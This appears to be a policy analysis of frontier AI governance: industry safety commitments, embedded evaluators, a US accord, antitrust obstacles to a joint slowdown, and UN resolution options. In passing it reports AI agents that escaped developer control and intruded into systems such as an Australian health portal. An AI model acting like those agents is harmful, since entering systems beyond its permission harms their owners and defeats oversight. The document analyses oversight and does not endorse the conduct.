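On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The law firm Freshfields thought it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies took part. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025, when the frameworks were due.

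Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. METR's earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that most of the twelve had published by March 2025, roughly on time. The signatories missing from METR's count include IBM, Samsung, Mistral AI and Z.ai.

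Nine of the policies included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development. All the signatories had promised to stop developing a model if necessary, but only 40 per cent had written down when they would do so.

Tech Monitor reported in 2024 that the companies had not agreed on a common definition of their thresholds, and they later chose quite different ones. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that helped an attacker no more than its competitors did could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. Each company also judges for itself whether its model has crossed the threshold.

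Anthropic's policy was one of the eight with conditions for halting development, and the company changed it two months after METR's count. The old version committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company promised to report regularly on risks and to publish safety goals. Its main argument for the change was that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

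This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but the change removes the pledge when people most need it, in a close race where nobody has a significant lead. Anthropic did not need any outside body's permission to make the change.

The Frontier Model Forum might have been where companies agreed on a common rule. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It funds safety research, publishes guidance and has an agreement under which members share information about weaknesses and threats. Unlike INPO, it does not inspect or grade its members.

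### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company's own use of an unreleased model can be dangerous, and many risks depend more on the company's procedures than on the model. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, was hoping to provide embedded evaluators itself, but its argument fits what OpenAI has disclosed.

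In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began with METR, an outside evaluator. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can demand redactions within narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

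Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks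 have whole teams of resident examiners.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

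Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its type so far. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Goodfire is hard to regard as an auditor because its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

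In a separate study, METR, an outside group, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

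Anthropic let METR publish the finding even though it was hard to reconcile with Amodei's call to slow down. But the company was preparing to sell shares, and investors may have liked the finding. A report that a model was too dangerous to release would be a better test of METR's independence.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four promises. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they break into other systems, and to give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works. It also promises to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee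 oversee the results.

Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. All the signatories are American.

The promise of an outside audit is the vaguest part of the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and provides for no government-appointed auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord's text supports her criticism.

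On 3 December officials met the companies and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to have its internal team and outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to review compliance by 31 January as well.

Another set of promises, the ten Dumfries House Principles, was reported the following day. The British Ditchley Foundation drafted them, and LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed them.

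| Arrangement | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No official body; METR and others read the published policies | Bad publicity |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | No outside inspector | No published penalty |
| Anthropic's safety policy (February 2026) | Anthropic; METR has reviewed some risk reports | Bad publicity; possible state penalty in California |
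| Embedded evaluators (autumn 2026) | Organisations that the company chooses | Published criticism, within agreed limits |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Auditors that the company chooses; its own board | Bad publicity; possible action by the Federal Trade Commission |

### How the AI promises compare

The condition for self-governance that AI best meets is a small number of firms, since a handful of companies train the most capable models. But the accord leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer. The Seoul commitments covered more companies, but some failed to publish a policy, including Z.ai, whose open model was only months behind the leading models in cyber attacks. An agreement among a few leading companies, like the one among DNA suppliers, does little to restrain the company a determined user would turn to next.

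AI companies share a reputation to some extent. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers several of them at once, and a disaster at one would probably bring regulation for all. But they also compete, and a rival's scandal can win them customers. In 1979 most electricity companies were local monopolies, so they could not easily take customers from the owner of Three Mile Island. That made it much easier for the companies to share embarrassing information.

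Outside audit has improved most. Before 2026 no frontier developer was known to have given outsiders access close to an employee's. METR is also free to publish its findings, while INPO keeps its reports private. But INPO's members cannot choose their inspectors. An evaluator that needs a developer's invitation may soften its criticism to keep its access, and the public would have no way of knowing.

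Self-governance is weakest at excluding companies that don't take part or comply. No AI company loses its insurance, customers or computing power by leaving the Frontier Model Forum or ignoring the accord. Cloud companies, insurers or chip makers could change this by refusing to deal with developers that lack a recent audit. Nvidia has signed the accord and sells chips to most of the industry, so its refusal would hurt developers a great deal, but Nvidia would lose the sales.

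The June order against Anthropic proved that governments can threaten AI companies. But the threat does less to support private rules, because nobody has tied it to them. The accord states no consequence for breaking it and says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. Industry has also weakened government threats. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that June's executive order on early access to new models set a 30-day window, cut from 90 days in a May draft after companies objected.

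The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise, which would give the accord some force without a new law. But the commission would have to show that the company had misled people, and a promise to "aim" for something by January is difficult to break.

California law requires large developers to comply with the safety plans they publish, which makes a company's own rules enforceable in the state. But a company may change its plan if it publishes the new version and explains why. The state can therefore punish a developer that secretly ignores its promise to pause, but not one that openly withdraws the promise, as Anthropic did.

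### Competition law and a joint slowdown

If no company will pause alone, the alternative is for all of them to slow down together. Amodei's September essay urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". But an agreement among competitors to do so could be illegal.

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. Companies risk fines of up to 100 million dollars, and sometimes more, executives risk up to ten years in prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. European law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide sales.

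Good intentions are a weak defence under American antitrust law. An American engineers' association forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and companies may not decide otherwise.

A European case is closer to a slowdown in AI research. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on features of their systems for cleaning diesel exhaust, and so avoided competing to clean it better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the agreement. A court might treat AI developers differently, because they would be holding back a technology that might harm people rather than one that protected them. But the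 AI companies would also save billions on research and could charge more for their existing models, so a regulator would have good reason to be suspicious.

The same antitrust rules complicate any attempt to punish a developer by excluding it. If the leading companies agreed with their suppliers to cut off a developer that refused audits, the developer could call it a boycott by its rivals. A cloud company that cut off the developer on its own would face less legal risk.

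Companies can still lawfully share information about threats and help write technical standards that leave members free to compete. American courts protect joint lobbying, so companies can also ask together for a law that slows all of them. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. Anthropic can lawfully slow down by itself, but if it publicly offers to slow down whenever OpenAI does, a regulator might treat the offer as an invitation to collude.

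The best way around the obstacle is probably government permission. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and give them a defence against competition claims, as it did in 2020 for the supply of protective equipment during the pandemic. A similar agreement could let American laboratories jointly limit their largest training runs. It would not protect them from European competition law or give Chinese developers a reason to join.

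## A Resolution 1540 for AI developers

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, and an agreement among American companies leaves foreign ones free to continue. The UN Security Council could in theory solve both problems with one resolution ordering every government to police AI developers. In 2004, it used Resolution 1540 to order every government to police private access to weapons of mass destruction. No government appears to have proposed such a resolution for AI, but researchers have proposed several similar measures. The Council held two debates that dealt with AI in the autumn of 2026.

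### Translating the three paragraphs

An AI version could keep the three main duties of the original, along with its system of reporting and assistance.

- *No state support.* Governments would give no money, contracts, computing power or shelter to a developer that trains models above a set threshold without a licence.
- *Criminal and licensing law.* Every state would make unlicensed work above the threshold a crime, and would also punish anyone who knowingly finances or assists it.
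- *Security and export controls.* States would make developers protect model weights from theft, keep a register of large stocks of AI chips, and require a licence to export either.
- *Reporting and assistance.* Governments would report to a committee within six months, as in 2004, and richer states would help others write laws and train inspectors.

Suppose a company builds a data centre in a country with no AI law and starts a training run of 10^26 operations. Under the resolution, that country would need a licensing office, and the company would commit a crime by starting the run without the office's approval. The countries that supplied the chips would have had to check the buyer. If the host government did nothing, other states could accuse it of breaking a binding duty, which they cannot do today.

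The compute threshold determines how many governments would have developers to regulate. If it were 10^24 operations, a training run could reach it with about 320 H100 chips in 90 days, and a mid-sized company could rent that many. A sensible resolution would put the heaviest duties on states that host large clusters, so that a small island state with no AI industry would not have to set up a licensing office.

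Two of Resolution 1540's duties would immediately cause problems if applied to AI developers. The ban on state support is aimed at governments that might arm terrorists, but governments openly support AI developers with defence contracts, land and electricity. Requiring a licence to export model weights would in practice mean requiring one to publish them, so countries that rely on open models would have good reason to object.

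### No treaty to build on

Resolution 1540 could be short because it built on three existing weapons treaties. Governments broadly agreed on what a chemical weapon is and that no private person has a legitimate reason to own one. International agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons employed inspectors who knew the materials and could advise on them.

AI has no counterpart to these treaties. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves each party some choice over how to address private companies. It sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. Such a limit would be hard to write, because the ability to find flaws in a hospital's software helps both those who repair the flaws and those who exploit them.

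Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that Resolution 1540 does not cover weapons that use AI because its text does not mention software or autonomous systems. She suggests either amending it to include AI or adopting a separate resolution on emerging technologies. Both options would involve closer work with private companies and more monitoring. Clara Punzi had already called for broadening Resolution 1540 in a 2024 paper, *New technologies and AI*, which focuses on how AI could help people develop or misuse weapons of mass destruction.

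Nicolini's proposal would not necessarily restrain a company that trains frontier models, because she is mainly concerned with weapons such as attack drones. Her case study is the war in Libya. In the best-known incident there, in 2020, forces fighting for the UN-recognised government used Turkish-made attack drones. Those forces did not count as non-state actors under Resolution 1540, so simply adding drones to its list would not have covered them. Her stronger point is that armed groups can buy such drones far more easily than nuclear material.

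Resolution 1540 may also cover more AI than she allows. Its ban on helping private groups obtain biological weapons applies whatever tools the helper uses. Its definition of "related materials" covers technology "included on national control lists" that could be used to design or make the weapons. If a model gives serious help with pathogens, a government could therefore put the model's weights on its control list and argue that the resolution obliges it to secure them. It is unclear whether one country's list would create duties for others. The argument fails for models that are dangerous only because they can break into computers or escape their developer's control, since neither danger involves nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

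### A licensed laboratory drops out

Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. This causes few problems with weapons, because no state has a reason to license a privately owned bomb.

With AI, the state would be licensing the dangerous activity itself. If the United States gave OpenAI a licence without conditions, OpenAI would no longer count as a non-state actor for that work. The ban would not apply to it, and the United States could still report that it had complied. The intrusions of 2026 came from the agents of lawful companies. An AI resolution that only banned unlicensed work would not cover the companies with the most capable models.

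It would have to state what every licence must contain. The incidents of 2026 suggest some minimum terms:

- The developer monitors its agents during training and testing as well as after release.
- It tells a foreign government within 72 hours of discovering that an agent has entered that government's systems.
- It protects unreleased weights to a fixed standard.
- It admits inspectors whom it did not choose and cannot dismiss.
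- It stops a training run or test if the regulator orders it to.

The notice period alone would have made a difference to Australia, because OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare intrusion by 15 August, 26 days before it did. Notice would not have prevented the intrusion, but real-time monitoring might have stopped it.

Resolution 1540 asked states for "appropriate" and "effective" laws without setting detailed terms. That vagueness was tolerable because governments already knew what they were forbidding. In an AI resolution, the same vagueness would let a state license almost anything, but a precise list would look much more like international regulation and attract more opposition.

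An AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would also not cover government projects. Resolution 1540 does not stop the nuclear powers from keeping their own bombs, and its AI equivalent would not restrict military laboratories. A government that disliked the licence terms could move a private developer's riskiest work into a state programme, where the company's engineers might go on doing the same work on the same computers under a different contract.

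### Keeping the threshold up to date

Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold as training became more efficient, and the Security Council is poorly suited to that. It has not changed the three main duties of Resolution 1540 since adopting them in 2004, and any change would need another vote.

The Council could instead let a committee adjust the threshold. But if that committee worked by consensus, as the 1540 Committee does, a member country could hold up a lower threshold that would cover more of its companies.

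The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a better procedure. Its parties first try to agree on faster cuts to chemicals the treaty already covers. If they cannot, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries binds all parties, including those that voted against the change. An AI treaty could work similarly, with governments accepting in advance that others might lower the threshold. States accepted this risk for a known list of chemicals that had a few producers and soon had good substitutes. The risk would be greater with a technology they expect to drive their economies.

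A relative criterion, such as the top-ten ranking in China's draft export controls, would adjust automatically as models improve. But the fifteenth-ranked model may be as dangerous as the top model was a year earlier, so a rule covering only the top ten would stop controlling each capability just as it was becoming widespread.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. The treaty would commit governments not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in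 their jurisdiction from doing so, which closes the gap for state projects.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both already published, were trained with roughly four and five times the permitted maximum, so the draft would prohibit training equivalent models in the same way.

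Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. This limit fits the thresholds fairly well. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations, and almost five years to reach the 10^24 at which runs are banned. A private group could therefore break the monitoring rule in secret within a few weeks, but would find it very hard to carry out a banned run unless it pooled several stocks of this size.

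Better algorithms would weaken the limit. At the rate of progress that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, a model equal to DeepSeek-R1 would fit under the ban after about 16 months. Scher and colleagues expect this and would therefore also prohibit research that makes training more efficient or undermines inspection. This prohibition would be the most intrusive part of the plan because governments would be policing what scientists study. It would also be the hardest part to enforce against individuals. Researchers can email each other ideas for better algorithms, which are harder to track than bulky chips from a few factories, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers.

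A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues' rough guess is that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before others did. The draft therefore includes sanctions against countries that stay out and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

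If that action involved force, it would have to comply with the UN Charter, which allows a state to use force against another only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A coalition that bombed a data centre without authorisation would have to claim that an unfinished AI model amounted to an armed attack, which goes far beyond the usual meaning of self-defence. The paper concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that under it the United States would lose its lead and people would lose useful AI. The paper accepts these losses because it considers even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller has little reason to accept them.

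### Proposals aimed at outlaws

Most diplomacy has concentrated on an easier target, private groups that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to see armed with AI. In January 2026 the Brookings Institution published four essays from an unofficial dialogue that it runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes that the two governments do three things:

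- agree on common safety guidelines for models, including limits on help with cyber attacks and with biological or chemical weapons
- share information about people who have tried to misuse AI
- set up emergency lines, so that a group which disguised its attack as the other country's could not start a wider crisis

The guidelines would affect developers most. Chan wants to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which somebody refused by an American model turns to a Chinese one, or the reverse. Common rules for the two countries would cover most of the leading models, but would be less effective for those with published weights, which users can alter. If the countries shared information, a government could describe a dissident as a threat and ask the other country's companies for his records, so the two sides would first have to agree on a narrow list of crimes.

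The other three essays reply to Chan. Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence scholar, notes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier, and that nobody has agreed on inspections for the biological convention. He doubts that the two countries can do enough while they are preparing to use these technologies against each other. Qi Haotian is more optimistic, but thinks cooperation will work only if it deals with specific dangers, proceeds in small steps and does not hold back poorer countries' development.

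Zheng Lefeng asks whether the nuclear system offers a model for AI. He says it kept bombs from private groups through strict control of materials, national laws that governments had to enforce on their own firms, and a shared conviction that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. He thinks the system cannot be copied directly, because AI is cheap, commercial and easy to reproduce. He still wants the two countries to work through the UN to clarify what states must do to prevent misuse, and to build a wider agreement from there. This comes close to an AI version of Resolution 1540, but Zheng says the aim is not to constrain either country's AI development, so regulating the leading developers would be left to their governments.

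### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without substantive results. That November, in Lima, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" with China on non-state actors and AI. He was describing an intention, and neither government is known to have published a text.

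By September the United States and China had moved on to AI incidents, and had discussed a system for notifying each other of those serious enough to affect national security, according to the Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. President Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September and said there that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The next day the United States announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

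A notification system can help with the third of the four steps, detection, but it does not require either government to regulate companies. Its value depends on whether a government will admit an embarrassing accident to its main rival. The nuclear precedent is mixed. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had found the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring states to notify others at once of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The Soviet Union, China and the United States all joined.

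Sweden could detect the radiation from Chernobyl, so Moscow had little to gain from further silence. Australia's health agency, by contrast, did not notice when an AI agent entered its portal. A government can pass on only what its companies tell it, so it would need a domestic reporting law before it could reliably keep a promise to notify other states. Even with such a law, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have alerted Australia.

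### The Security Council in 2026

The Council discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but its meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the Council's presidency, convened the meeting. French officials argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI spreads expertise that people can use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. This argument matters legally because the Council can bind states only after it finds a threat to the peace.

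*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, called for licensing frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists more modest requests on which the experts largely agreed. Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted a shared system for reporting AI incidents. Amodei also proposed ways for states to check one another's promises, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents do.

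Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any global regulator. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted the Council to concentrate on sharing good practice. He told other governments that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and "you should do the same for your people", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

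China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation and more cross-border cooperation. According to 尚 and 谭's Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), the Russian delegate said that countries should decide on controls for themselves and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. Russia had also warned against Western-led rules in a Council debate in December 2024, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*.

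Latvia convened the debate of 24 November on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight and said that accountability must reach the companies that build AI. India raised the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state actors, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). El Balad's *الصين* reports that Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology and warned against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers.

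So far the practical results are small. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that a new informal group of Council experts on technology first met on 18 November, and that an attempt by about 100 countries to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons had just failed in Geneva. Countries had been discussing those weapons since 2014, and the weapons are much easier to define than a dangerous AI model.

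### What the veto allows

A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The last column of this table is an inference from what the permanent members said in the autumn of 2026.

| Permanent member | Stated position | What it might veto |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Each country should legislate for itself; no global regulator | Prescribed licence terms and foreign inspectors |
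| China | More cooperation, mainly through the UN; no technological barriers | Export controls on chips |
| Russia | Controls set nationally; talks by consensus between governments | Prescribed licence terms; inspection by outsiders |
| France | Common rules and a global system for governing AI | No obvious part |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are open | No obvious part |

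The United States and China each have a reason to block an essential part of the resolution. American officials oppose international rules for American laboratories. Chinese officials would see controls on chips as UN approval for the chip restrictions Washington has imposed on China since 2022. A text that omitted both parts might pass, but it would be little more than a request for national laws of some kind.

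The form of Resolution 1540 suits the American position better than Kratsios's speech implies, because it set up no global regulator and required each country to pass laws for its own people. But in 2004 the United States already wanted the laws that other countries had to pass, and mostly had them itself. An AI version would require new American laws for companies that the president has promised not to "stifle". Careful wording would not remove the American objection, which is to the obligation itself.

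A ban on using AI to make biological weapons has a better chance. All five permanent members belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to help verify compliance with it. Such a resolution could require states to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and hosting companies report attempts to obtain help with pathogens. Both duties would close gaps, but neither would have applied to OpenAI's escaped agents.

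The United States and China would be legally bound by the resolution like everyone else, but either could veto sanctions against itself or a friendly state. Smaller states would face the threat of punishment for failing to police their developers, while the two countries with most of the world's AI computing power would not. Unless the resolution had an expiry date, a permanent member could also block its repeal against the wishes of the other fourteen Council members, so a badly chosen licence system might last as long as one government found it useful.

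These positions could change quickly after a disaster. The Council adopted Resolution 1373, its broad order against the financing of terrorism, 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That is too little time to work out licence terms for AI laboratories, so governments would probably use whatever draft already existed. The intrusions of 2026 killed nobody and did not change these positions. The American government responded to them with voluntary promises from its companies.
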